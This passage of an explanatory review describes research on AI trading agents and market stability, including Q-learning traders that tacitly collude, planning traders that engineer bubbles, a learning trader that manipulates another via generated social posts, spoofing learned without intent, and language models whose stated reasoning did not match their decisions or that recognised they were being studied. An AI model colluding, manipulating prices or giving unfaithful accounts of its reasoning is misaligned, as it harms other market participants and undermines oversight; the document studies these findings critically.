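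Price errors arise as wealth shifts among the strategies in this way. For most divisions of wealth, volatility is low and nearly constant, but it rises sharply beyond a boundary where trend followers have a lot of wealth and value investors have little. In a typical 200-year run, the market crossed this boundary several times, causing a burst of volatility each time. The worst bursts came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

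The wealth of the three funds explained 79% of the variation in volatility in this run and 33% of the variation in price errors. Scholl and colleagues call the predictions very good, but they tested them on the same 200 years they had used to fit the formula. Accurate predictions for a different run would have been stronger evidence that a regulator could use wealth to anticipate turbulence.

### Why a strategy that passes a small test may fail at scale

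The usual way to test a strategy is a backtest, which calculates what it would have earned at past prices. A backtest assumes that the strategy's own orders would not have changed those prices. This is reasonable for a small trader, but it means the backtest doesn't show how trading larger amounts would affect the results.

Whether Farmer's value investors destabilize the market depends on how much capital they have. In the example above, their first purchases closed half of the gap, and the price settled. If they had three times as much capital and followed the same rule, their first purchases after a 10% rise in value would raise the price by 15%. They would then sell so much that the price fell to 7.5% below its starting point, and their next purchases would raise it to 26% above, with each swing larger than the last. The swings grow when the investors have more capital than they need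 to close the gap exactly with their first purchases, and die out when they have less.

In the simulated market of Scholl and colleagues, trend following is the most profitable strategy when trend followers hold a small share of the wealth, and volatility is low. As their wealth grows, returns become more volatile for both them and value investors. When they hold most of the wealth, the program sometimes can't find any price at which demand equals supply. A test in which trend followers held little wealth would show high profits and a calm market, but would not reveal these later problems.

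Ten traders using the same strategy with a tenth of the capital each move the price as much as one trader with all of it. A trading program that many clients use should therefore be tested with all their money combined. This is more urgent when the program is successful, because profitable strategies attract imitators, as Xia and colleagues note.

One alternative to a backtest is to run the strategy inside an artificial market that reacts to it. *Towards Evology* (2022) simulated value investors, trend followers and noise traders for 150 years from 500 different starting divisions of wealth. Value investors usually ended up with about 70% of the wealth, but when trend followers started with a large share, the other strategies died out early. A 2023 paper by Vié and Farmer, also titled *Towards Evology*, added index funds, small private investors and the earnings and dividends of 21 real companies.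 Users can add a fund with any strategy and watch how the others respond. The market is not yet realistic enough to judge a real strategy. Its share prices depend heavily on the private investors' random choices, and they are in the thousands, probably because all the money in the simulation can go into only 21 stocks.

### Objections and evidence

Scholl and colleagues' market has only three strategies, each used by a fund that never changes its rules. The researchers ask whether new strategies would make markets more or less stable. They tried adding a fund that uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that maximizes long-run growth. The fund usually survived for a long time, but it could borrow heavily during a long price rise and go bankrupt when the price fell, and the market was less stable with it. Later work allows for more variety. *Be Water* (2026), for example, uses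 a genetic algorithm to select among the strategies of 10,000 agents.

The results also depend on how the simulated price responds to orders. Farmer did not consider the price-impact rule accurate, and cites several empirical studies in which large orders moved prices less than proportionally. This difference affects a strategy's capacity. In the example with the 3% rise, if a $1 million order still moved the price by 1% but the impact grew only with the square root of the order size, the most profitable order would be $4 million instead of $1.5 million. Farmer's rule also assumes that the effect of an order lasts until other orders reverse it. The clearing rule avoids these assumptions. Using it, Scholl and colleagues found that the effects of wealth were so strong that the simple Lotka-Volterra equations were a poor approximation. Farmer's equations are therefore more useful for understanding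 why strategies depend on one another than for predicting how strongly they do.

Real data support some of the assumptions. Studies of investment funds have found that money follows past returns, as in the equation for capital. In one study, established funds that earned 25% in a year attracted new money worth about 50% of their capital, which corresponds to a reinvestment rate of 3, though most flows were much smaller. Bouchaud also cites several studies in which trend followers and value investors coexist in real markets.

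Checking who profits from whom is much harder, because researchers would have to know who is behind each trade. Scholl and colleagues could name only two empirical studies of market ecology, one by Andrei Kirilenko and others on the sudden crash of American stock prices in May 2010, and one by Federico Musciotto and others on investor behavior over many years. The figures for how fast returns fall as a strategy grows come only from the simulation. Regulators are better placed to measure this, since they potentially have access to the balance sheets of everyone in the market.

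## How learning traders come to collude and manipulate prices

The funds in Farmer's example could have earned more by agreeing to order less. In simulated markets, trading algorithms that learn by trial and error have achieved something similar without an agreement or any means of communication. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can come to collude either by learning to punish traders who order too much or by learning from unlucky losses to avoid large orders. The figures below come from the paper's March 2025 draft.

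### How the traders learn

The traders are Q-learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, that it can face and a column for every order it can place. Each cell holds an estimate of how much that order will earn in that state, including later profits. After every trade, the algorithm updates the one cell it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next state)

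The learning weight α sets how much the latest trade counts, and ρ sets how much later profits count. The main experiments used 0.01 for α and 0.95 for ρ. Suppose a cell holds 100, the trade earns 20, and the best value in the next state is 90. The new estimate is 20 + 0.95 × 90, or 105.5, and the cell moves 1% of the way toward it, to 100.055.

The algorithm either places the order with the highest value in its current row or picks an order at random, which lets it learn whether a neglected order has become better. Most orders are random at the start, but random orders gradually disappear.

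A state consists of the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value. It does not include the other traders' actions. With 31 price levels, 10 asset values and 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 cells.

### A market in which caution pays

The market extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, four kinds of participants trade a new asset, which Dou and colleagues compare to an option or future that is about to expire:

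- Two informed traders, played by the algorithms, know exactly what the asset will pay.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Some investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value of 1 and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees only the total of the informed and noise orders and sets the price. It tries to hold little of the asset itself and to keep the price close to the asset's value, which it estimates from the last 10,000 periods.

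When many investors ignore news, as in the main experiments, the market maker can pass nearly all orders on to them. The price is then almost exactly 1 + (informed orders + noise orders) / 500.

The table shows what this formula gives when the asset is worth 2 and there is no noise.

| Orders of the two informed traders | Price | Their profits |
|---|---|---|
| 167 and 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
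| 125 and 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

In the first row, the traders compete, and neither can gain by changing its own order. In the second, they act as a cartel and choose the orders that maximize their combined profit. But if one orders 125, the other earns more by ordering 187.5. Farmer's funds face the same prisoner's dilemma.

### Collusion through punishment

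In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how firms could sustain a cartel without seeing one another's actions. Everyone holds back as long as the price looks normal, but if it moves too far, everyone competes hard for a while. In the example, the trader who orders 187.5 gains 7.8 in that period. If both traders then order 167 for two periods in which the asset is again worth 2, each loses 6.9 per period compared with the cartel. The punishment costs each trader 13.9 in total, which is more than the 7.8 gained by breaking the cartel.

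This works only if traders can tell from the price who is ordering too much. Ordering 187.5 instead of 125 raises the price by 0.125. In the quiet version of the market, a typical noise order moves the price by only 0.0002, so the extra order stands out. In the noisy version, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.2, which hides the extra order.

Dou and colleagues prove that punishment can't sustain collusion when noise is heavy or when few investors ignore news, even if there is little noise. In the second case, the market maker sets the price mainly by what the orders reveal about the asset's value. To avoid giving their information away, informed traders keep their orders small compared with the noise, so the price again reveals little about their trades. Collusion sustained by punishment therefore requires both low noise and inefficient prices.

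Q-learning algorithms learn to punish through the values in their tables, without reasoning about punishment. At first, most orders are random, and aggressive orders earn the most against random opponents. Once random orders become rare, both algorithms trade aggressively, profits shrink, and the values of aggressive orders fall. The algorithms seldom place cautious orders during this period, so those orders' values change little. In states that follow a modest price, the values of aggressive orders eventually fall below those of cautious orders, and both algorithms become cautious. Their caution produces another modest price, which keeps them in those states. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest value, so both algorithms return to them.

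To check this account, Dou and colleagues waited until the algorithms had finished learning, then used an unexpected noise order to push the price against the informed traders. A push equal to 0.25% of a typical informed order changed nothing. Pushes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both algorithms trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and a little more aggressively in the period after that.

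In another test, the experimenters forced one algorithm to order more for a single period. That algorithm earned more and the other earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual.

In the quiet market, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit that a cartel would make. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors. When the experimenters removed the last price from the state, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the algorithms were using the price to enforce cautious trading.

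### Collusion through a learning bias

Heavy noise rules out punishment, but the algorithms still earned more than they would have by competing, because Q-learning corrects some mistakes more readily than others.

Suppose an algorithm values an aggressive order at 10 and a cautious one at 6, α is one half, and later profits are ignored. The algorithm places the aggressive order just as noise traders happen to trade heavily in the same direction. The price moves against it, and it loses 30. The value of the aggressive order falls to ½ × 10 + ½ × (−30), or −10, so the algorithm now prefers the cautious order. Once it stops placing random orders, it never tries the aggressive one again, so the low estimate is never corrected, even though the loss was bad luck.

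Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the aggressive order had earned 50, its value would have risen to 30, and the algorithm would have kept using it. Ordinary profits of 10 would then have brought the value down to 20, then 15, then 12.5.

With the α of 0.01 in the main experiments, a single loss matters much less. It would take 11 losses of 30 in a row to push an algorithm's estimate for the aggressive order below 6. But the algorithms trade for millions of periods, and noise affects large orders more. In the noisy market, a typical noise order changes the profit on an order of 167 by 33 and the profit on an order of 125 by 25. The algorithms are therefore more likely to abandon aggressive orders because of bad luck. Each algorithm's caution leaves more profit for the other, as in a cartel.

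When the experimenters forced one algorithm to order more in this market, it again earned more at the other's expense. But the other didn't react, and the first returned to its cautious orders in the next period. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to collusion through "artificial intelligence", which relies on punishment.

More noise weakens collusion that relies on punishment but strengthens collusion that comes from the learning bias, so the algorithms' extra profit is smallest at medium noise. Giving later profits more weight helps punishment work but has little effect on the bias.

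Whether the learning bias counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on pricing algorithms, which looked for punishment, might not count it. They call an outcome collusive if traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain temporarily at the others' expense by deviating. The learning bias meets both conditions, and its effects on the market are similar to those of collusion sustained by punishment.

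### Who pays for the collusion

The table shows average profits per period in markets where many investors ignore news. The market maker roughly breaks even in all three.

| Market | Each informed trader | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Noisy | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very noisy | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion causes only a small part of these losses. In the quiet market, two competing traders would have earned about 49 each, so the investors who ignore news would have lost about 98 anyway.

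Collusion also makes the price less accurate, because cautious orders reveal less of the traders' information. In the example with an asset worth 2, traders who capture 75% of the cartel's extra profit each order about 146 instead of 167. The price is then 1.58 instead of 1.67, a quarter further from the true value. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by how much informed orders vary compared with noise orders, and by that measure it falls by about 23%.

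In the simulations, both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and less accurate. Both also reduced liquidity, meaning the market maker had to hold more of the asset after a given noise order. In the quiet market, the algorithms' share of the cartel's extra profit shrank as the number of informed traders grew beyond four.

### Doubts about the experiments

The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies stopped changing. At one trade per second around the clock, that is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Faster trading would shorten the wait, but each algorithm places every possible order at random about 1.3 million times while learning, and a real firm would bear the losses. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator instead. But the algorithms in the experiments learned against each other from the start, and algorithms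 that firms trained separately might not coordinate when they met.

The simplicity of the algorithms is a less serious objection. Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is transparent and more advanced methods build on it. They note that real trading systems may work differently. When they added a longer price history or past orders to the state, collusion through punishment became stronger. The results also held when the market maker was a Q-learning algorithm.

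Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such experiments are more credible than experiments with people, because an algorithm doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory or a real market. That is true of Q-learning but not of all AI traders, since several of the language models in Saxena and colleagues' experiment recognized the study they were in. Even when an algorithm can't tell the difference, the simulated market can still be unrealistic. Real traders, for example, don't know exactly what an asset will pay, unlike the simulated ones.

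The main experiments also gave both traders the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues write that identical designs help both kinds of collusion but aren't necessary. To test this, they gave the two traders different learning weights, using every combination of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. An algorithm with a low weight learns more slowly but more accurately, because no single trade can skew its estimates much.

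In the quiet market, the traders colluded in every combination, and each got between 30% and 80% of its share of the cartel's extra profit. A better learner didn't gain at the other's expense. When both traders used a weight of 0.1, each got about 30%. When one of them switched to 0.01, each got about 70%.

The results were very different in the noisy market. The table shows a trader's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a cartel member earns.

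| | Other trader's weight is 0.001 | Other trader's weight is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's own weight is 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Trader's own weight is 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The accurate learner does better whichever learner the other trader uses, so both firms have a reason to improve their algorithms. If both do, their extra profit falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Collusion through a learning bias should therefore disappear if firms compete to build better learners.

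Dou and colleagues answer this objection with an experiment in which the algorithms also learned which learning weight to use. The algorithms often settled on high weights, so in effect they colluded to learn badly. This answer is only partly convincing, because a firm doesn't have to choose its weight by Q-learning. An engineer who tested a high and a low weight against a rival using a high one would see that the low weight earned more.

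These traders were all Q-learning algorithms. Language models have produced similar results, but mainly as sellers of goods. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 agents that set prices soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices. Language models that decided how much to sell divided markets among themselves. In a double auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message one another. When researchers used automatic methods to improve the models' instructions, the models reached stable prices near the monopoly level, and the strategy carried over to new markets.

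These findings make it less likely that tacit collusion is unique to Q-learning. They don't show that language models with private information about an asset would collude as traders. High prices also don't always mean collusion, as the auctions of Struski and colleagues showed.

### Bubbles that traders plan together

The algorithms in the collusion experiments react to past results. Other versions of Q-learning can also anticipate what will happen next. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), a follow-up project with Goldstein and Ji, studies traders that pursue long-term goals by anticipating the effects of their current actions.

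Goldstein reports that planning traders learned to manipulate prices together in a market with trend followers. When the asset's value rose, they bought so much that the price went well above that value. Trend followers bought too, and the planning traders then sold until the price fell back to the asset's value. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes this fall as a crash-like reversal. Traders that only reacted to past results didn't manipulate prices this way.

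A simple example shows where the profit comes from. Suppose each block of shares bought raises the price by 1, and each block sold lowers it by 1. News raises a share's value from 100 to 102. Traders who just act on the news buy two blocks, pay 101 on average and gain 1 per share. Traders who plan ahead buy four blocks, which takes the price to 104. Trend followers respond by buying three more, and the price reaches 107. The planning traders then sell all four blocks, which lowers the price to 103. They paid 102 on average and received 105, so they gain 3 per share on twice as many shares. The trend followers paid 105.5 on average for shares worth 102.

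The planning traders also have to trust each other, because whoever sells first gets close to 107 and whoever sells last gets little more than 103. Goldstein says the mechanism that keeps them cooperating resembles the punishment in the earlier experiments but is more complex.

In the bubbles of Hommes and colleagues, people extrapolated a trend and nobody planned the rise. Here, some traders create the trend because they expect others to extrapolate it. The effect on prices is also worse than in the earlier collusion experiments, where cautious traders left the price too close to its average. The traders who create trends push the price past the asset's value and back, which makes it more volatile.

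Goldstein gives no figures for the traders' profits or the size of the bubbles. The scheme also depends on trend followers who buy into each new rise and never learn from their losses, an assumption that Arthur and colleagues had criticized in older models.

### A trader that learned to influence others through posts

Traders can also move prices by changing what others believe. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning trader access to a simulated social media feed. The trader used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of values. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood between −1 and 1. A small Llama language model from Meta then turned the mood and the latest orders into a post by an "opinionated stock analyst".

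A second trader read a sample of the posts about once a minute. It used another language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then bought when the mood was mostly positive and sold when it was mostly negative. Both traders operated in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for eight companies and one fund.

The learning trader's only goal was to increase the value of its holdings, and it was not told what its two numbers meant. It earned an average of $803 with access to the feed and $533 without it, and access increased its profit for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to influence the other trader's orders for its own benefit. This resembles a pump and dump, in which someone talks up a share before selling it.

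The 50% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For most of the securities, the standard deviation of profits between trials was $1,300 to $2,700, compared with an average gain of $270, and Byrd reports no test of whether chance could explain the gain. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of data the trader had learned from. In an earlier test without the second trader, the learning trader made hundreds of dollars on data it had seen and only $20 on new data.

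The supposed victim also lost only about $2.50 more than before, far less than the learning trader gained. Most of the extra profit must therefore have come from the replayed orders of real traders, which couldn't react to the new prices. Traders in a live market might have withdrawn or traded against the manipulator. The trader who read the posts didn't learn either, and Byrd suggests replacing it with one that could learn to ignore a misleading feed.

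### Why the law fits badly

Dou and colleagues argue that competition law can't deal with this kind of collusion because enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent. The algorithms exchange no messages, and the firms that use them may not know about the collusion. The focus on communication reflects a common view that people can rarely sustain collusion without talking to each other. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion in financial markets, alongside securities law. Enforcement is also difficult in finance because traders often have lawful reasons to communicate, and it is hard to distinguish lawful from unlawful communication.

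Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a different approach to markets with many algorithms but doesn't propose a specific rule. Regulators could judge algorithms by their behavior. For example, they could copy the experimenters' test by running firms' algorithms together in a simulator, pushing the price and checking whether the algorithms all start trading aggressively.

Such a test could reveal collusion sustained by punishment but would miss collusion that comes from the learning bias, because algorithms colluding that way don't react. The regulator would have to show that these algorithms' orders are smaller than they would be under competition, which requires knowing what the traders knew about the asset. Even then, it is hard to say what a firm did wrong if its algorithm merely became cautious after losses.

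The law may be easier to apply when many firms buy their algorithms from one supplier. Dou and colleagues compare this to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a common supplier coordinates its customers. But they add that firms may end up with similar systems by accident, in which case there is again no agreement to find.

Rules against manipulation have a similar gap. Byrd notes that American law has treated pump and dump schemes as fraud since at least 1934 and has banned spoofing since 2010. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others see supply or demand that doesn't exist. In an earlier study, Byrd found that a learning trader can discover spoofing by itself when other traders watch the order book. The trader cancels its orders because doing so has been profitable before, and its owner may never have intended it to spoof.

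Language models write down reasons for their decisions, but one study that Ren and colleagues describe found these reasons to be unreliable evidence of intent. The most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its written reasoning didn't match how it made its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

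## How a small shock becomes a crash

Goldstein's planning traders caused a crash-like reversal on purpose, but a crash can also start with a modest, unplanned loss. The loss forces some traders to sell, their sales lower the price, and the lower price forces others to sell. Debt is the best-known reason for forced selling, but automatic rules for limiting risk can have the same effect. An AI adviser may apply the same rule for millions of clients.

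### Selling to repay a loan

Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own capital and a loan of 80. Its leverage, the value of its shares divided by its capital, is 5, the most its bank allows. If the share price falls by 5%, the shares are worth 95 but the fund still owes 80, so its capital is 15, which supports holdings of only 75. The bank then makes a margin call, a demand that the fund bring its leverage back down to 5. The fund could do this by repaying 4 of the loan with fresh money, which would leave it with a debt of 76 and capital of 19. If it has none, it has to sell shares worth 20 and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan.

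A second fund also holds shares worth 100 but has 24 of its own capital. After the 5% fall, its capital is 19, which is just enough to support holdings of 95, so it doesn't have to sell. But suppose the first fund's sale of 20 lowers the price by another 2%. The second fund's shares are now worth 93.1 and its capital is 17.1, which supports only 85.5, so it has to sell 7.6. The first fund has also lost money on its remaining shares and has to sell another 6. If all further sales move the price at the same rate, the price ends up almost 10% below its starting point after an original shock of only 5%. A fund without debt wouldn't be forced to sell, and could even buy the shares the others have to sell.

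*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market with this mechanism. Its ten funds are all value investors, which buy more of the asset as its price falls further below its value and hold none when the price is above it. The funds differ only in how aggressively they buy. Noise traders make up the rest of the market. Banks lend to the funds up to a limit, and outside investors move money to funds that have done well.

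When the funds could not borrow, they calmed the market slightly, and returns stayed close to a bell curve. With a leverage limit of 10, large falls became far more common. In a bell curve, a fall of four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than a fall of two. In the simulated market, doubling the size of a large fall made it only about six times rarer. For American stocks, it makes the fall about eight times rarer, which the simulation matched at a leverage limit of about 7.5.

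The largest falls all happened when at least one fund was at its borrowing limit. The noise traders' orders just before a crash were not unusual, so the size of the shock did not explain the size of the fall. Value investors normally support the price by buying when it drops, but if they have borrowed enough, they have to sell when the share is cheapest.

Each bank's leverage limit protects that bank, but together the limits produce the fat tails. Banks often also lower their limits after turbulent periods. In the simulation, this policy caused more defaults than a fixed limit when the maximum leverage was between 7 and 15. The adjustable limit was never higher than the fixed one, but lowering it for every fund at the same time makes them all sell together.

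Funds also have little reason to limit their leverage. When nine funds had a leverage limit of 3, the tenth earned more and attracted more money with a higher limit. The most aggressive funds therefore grew in calm periods, which raised average leverage until a crash wiped those funds out.

Leverage alone may not be enough to cause fat tails. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) varies both the traders' leverage and how strongly the price is tied to fundamental value. In that simulation, leverage produced fat tails only where the tie was weak. Volatility clustering roughly doubled as the tie weakened but hardly depended on leverage, which contradicts Thurner and colleagues' claim that leverage causes it. The two simulations agree better on fat tails, because the tie is also weak in Thurner and colleagues' market, where noise traders close only 1% of their gap to fundamental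 value each period.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The clearest real case of such a spiral among computer-driven traders involved market-neutral funds, which were supposed to be safe from market falls. These funds buy shares that their models rate as cheap and bet against an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so a general rise or fall hardly affects them.

Funds with similar positions can hurt each other. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, it sells its cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones it had shorted. The cheap shares fall and the expensive ones rise, so a fund with similar positions loses on both, even if the market average doesn't move.

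Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that this is what happened. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used transaction records to date the selling more precisely. Together the two papers suggest this sequence:

- In July, portfolios like those of the funds slowly lost value, probably because one or more funds were already selling.
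- On August 1, a short burst of selling lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m.
- On August 6, heavier selling began when the market opened and ended at about 1 p.m.
- On August 7 and 8, many quantitative funds lost heavily, although the stock market as a whole moved little. From August 8, market makers seem to have withdrawn some of their capital.
- On August 9, the S&P 500 index fell by nearly 3%, and most of the funds kept losing.
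- On August 10, much of the movement reversed.

Press reports put the funds' losses for the month at 5% to 30%. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Many funds had cut their positions on the way down, which added to the losses and made them miss part of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo think the first seller was probably a large fund or trading desk that needed cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on loans linked to the American housing market. They also explain that the strategy had become so fragile because its profits shrank as more money followed it, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Farmer's theory predicts the falling profits, and the borrowing made them dangerous for everyone using the strategy.

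Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence is indirect because the funds' positions are secret. They inferred the losses from simulated portfolios, and they inferred that market makers had withdrawn because a simulated strategy lost money that week but not before or after. The quick rebound on August 10 is a good argument for forced selling, because a fall caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day.

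### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American stock indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of the 2010 crash when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company sold 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. Its program started at 2:32 p.m. and aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

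High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling too. With few other buyers, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, which led the fund company's program to sell faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

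At 2:45:28, a safety mechanism at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in the futures contract. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders normally hold small positions for short periods, which is enough to keep trading smooth on most days but could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes.

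### Market makers who leave together

In both crashes, the traders who usually take the other side were too few or too cautious. Learning agents can cause the same problem in markets that run without human dealers. In many cryptocurrency markets, people trade with a pool of two currencies instead of through an order book, and a formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 1,000 coins and $100,000, the price is $100. A buyer who pays in $1,000 receives 9.9 coins, and the price rises to $102.

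*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) analyzes such a market mathematically. In its model, each price change is the effect of random news plus a push from traders. The push is in the same direction as the last price change if trend followers dominate, and in the opposite direction if traders who bet on reversals dominate.

When the push is as large as a typical piece of news, the two markets have the same volatility, trading volume and number of falling periods. But a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second, because a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time in the first and 16% in the second. A regulator could distinguish the markets by counting how often a price move continues in the same direction, but not by watching volatility alone. Even if the push is only a tenth as large as the news,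 about 2,700 periods are enough to identify its direction with at most a 5% chance of error.

Traders who seek profit make runs of falling prices longer. In Aldridge's model, they can earn money by buying just before the trend followers do, but not by betting against them, because nothing pulls the price back to a fundamental value. Riding the trend also becomes more profitable as more traders do it. In one simulation, when 15% of the learning traders started out riding the trend, nearly all of them gave it up. When 40% started that way, 98% of the traders ended up doing it, and runs of falls lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6.

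Market makers, who earn a fee for taking the other side of trades, shorten the runs. But they lose money on long trends, so each is safer when the others stay. In Aldridge's worked example, where the trend followers' capital is 0.3, all the market makers leave when the trend riders' capital reaches 0.51 and return only when it drops below 0.21. A small increase in the riders' capital can therefore remove all the market makers, and a small decrease doesn't bring them back.

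So far, real price data do not directly support this mechanism. Aldridge compares the theory with two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies and finds that successive price moves were almost unrelated. Large falls did cluster, but mainly because volatile hours tended to follow one another, an effect the model leaves out.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent trained on the same data. One was rewarded for steady profit, another for frequent trading, and the third for following recent price moves. The trend-following agent had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy loss, while the frequent trader had rare, long ones. These results come from one training run per agent. The experiment does not show how the agents would interact, because they were never run together and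 their orders did not move the price.

Aldridge's separate analysis shows that the design also helps explain why the losses were short. The trend-following agent could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and it sold down one level after each fall, so its heavy losses could last at most two periods. In a real market, those sales would have pushed the price down for everyone else. An agent that appears to recover quickly when tested alone may therefore prolong a crash.

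### Learning agents in a crisis game

Some crises happen because traders expect them. If investors believe a government will give up a fixed exchange rate, they sell the currency, and their sales may force the government to give it up. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, had two Q-learning traders play a game that models this situation.

Each trader either attacks the currency, at a cost of 18, or stays out and earns nothing. A successful attack pays an amount equal to the pressure on the currency. If the pressure is below 0, every attack fails, and if it is 100 or more, one attacker is enough. Between those levels, an attack succeeds only if both traders attack. When the pressure is at least 18 but below 100, both traders attacking and both staying out are equilibria, since neither trader gains by being the only one to change.

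When the pressure stayed the same from round to round, the algorithms almost always learned to attack if it was above 36 and to stay out if it was below. At 36, an attack breaks even for a trader who thinks the other will attack half the time, since half of 36 equals the cost of 18. The algorithms learned this threshold without communicating or knowing the pressure in advance. In the human experiment Yang uses for comparison, which involved a different coordination game, pairs settled on the risky choice only about 12% of the time.

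In other runs, the pressure changed every round and each trader received a private estimate of it. When the estimates were poor, the algorithms attacked more readily than people do in similar experiments, because people become cautious when they know little. People attacked more readily than the algorithms when the estimates were accurate. If this carries over to real markets, learning algorithms would increase the risk of a crisis most when information is worst.

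A higher learning weight made the algorithms more cautious, as it did in the experiments of Dou and colleagues. It raised the point at which they attacked from about 36 to about 40, and in this game that caution makes a crisis less likely.

Yang also gave the traders random numbers unrelated to the pressure. When each trader saw its own number, some learned to attack when it was low and stay out when it was high. When both saw the same number, they always attacked. Yang concludes that the algorithms mistake noise for information. The results with private numbers support this, but the results with the shared number don't. The average pressure was 50, so two traders who always attack earn more than 30 per round after the cost, which makes always attacking a sensible choice for traders that ignore the number.

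### AI advisers that sell at the same time

Rules that require selling after a loss can cause forced selling even without debt. By October 1987, when stock markets crashed, investors had placed $60 billion to $90 billion of American shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that called for selling as prices fell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines whether AI advisers could recreate this situation among millions of small investors.

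The study simulates advisers that follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. Each adviser forms views on 20 large American companies, and these partly resemble the views of other advisers that use the same model provider. Clients ask for advice more often after large market moves, and the adviser also checks the client's risk every day. Half of the advisers cut holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after the client has lost 15%. The advisers' orders move prices, and the underlying price changes come from real data for 1990 to 2022.

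By the earlier formula for correlated traders, all these advisers together have only about 2.0 independent views. One provider accounts for 80.5% of chatbot use in the data that Kohli relies on. Perfect variety among providers would raise the number only to 3.5 because, according to Ross and colleagues, models from different companies also tend to agree.

Kohli measures the five-day price falls that the AI advisers' own orders cause and reports the size that only the largest 1% exceed. This tail loss is 0.62% when the advisers manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. Depending on market share, these losses are 1.47 to 1.90 times those caused by older automated advisers with the same views, which review each client every 21 trading days on staggered dates. The estimates are rough. At a 5% share, the ratio is 1.82 ± 0.79, so the difference could be close to zero.

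The danger is mostly in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI advisers managing 10% of the market, prices fell about 8.6 percentage points further. In the longer 2008 decline, the advisers sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the low was no deeper. Ordinary volatility is a poor warning sign, since it rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% a year even when the advisers managed 15% of the market.

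The table shows how several changes affected the tail loss when the advisers managed 5% of the market.

| Change to the advisers | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | about 0% |
| Large random variations in each adviser's views | +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the advisers' daily orders when trading is heavy | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds and settings for different clients | −52% |
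| The last three changes together | −63% |

Kohli concludes that synchronized automatic rules, not the concentration of model providers, cause the market-wide selling. The advisers' views mostly move money from one share to another, while the risk rules make clients sell everything at the same time. The combined changes had no measurable cost for clients, but adding random variation to the advisers' views made clients trade far more and cost them the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year.

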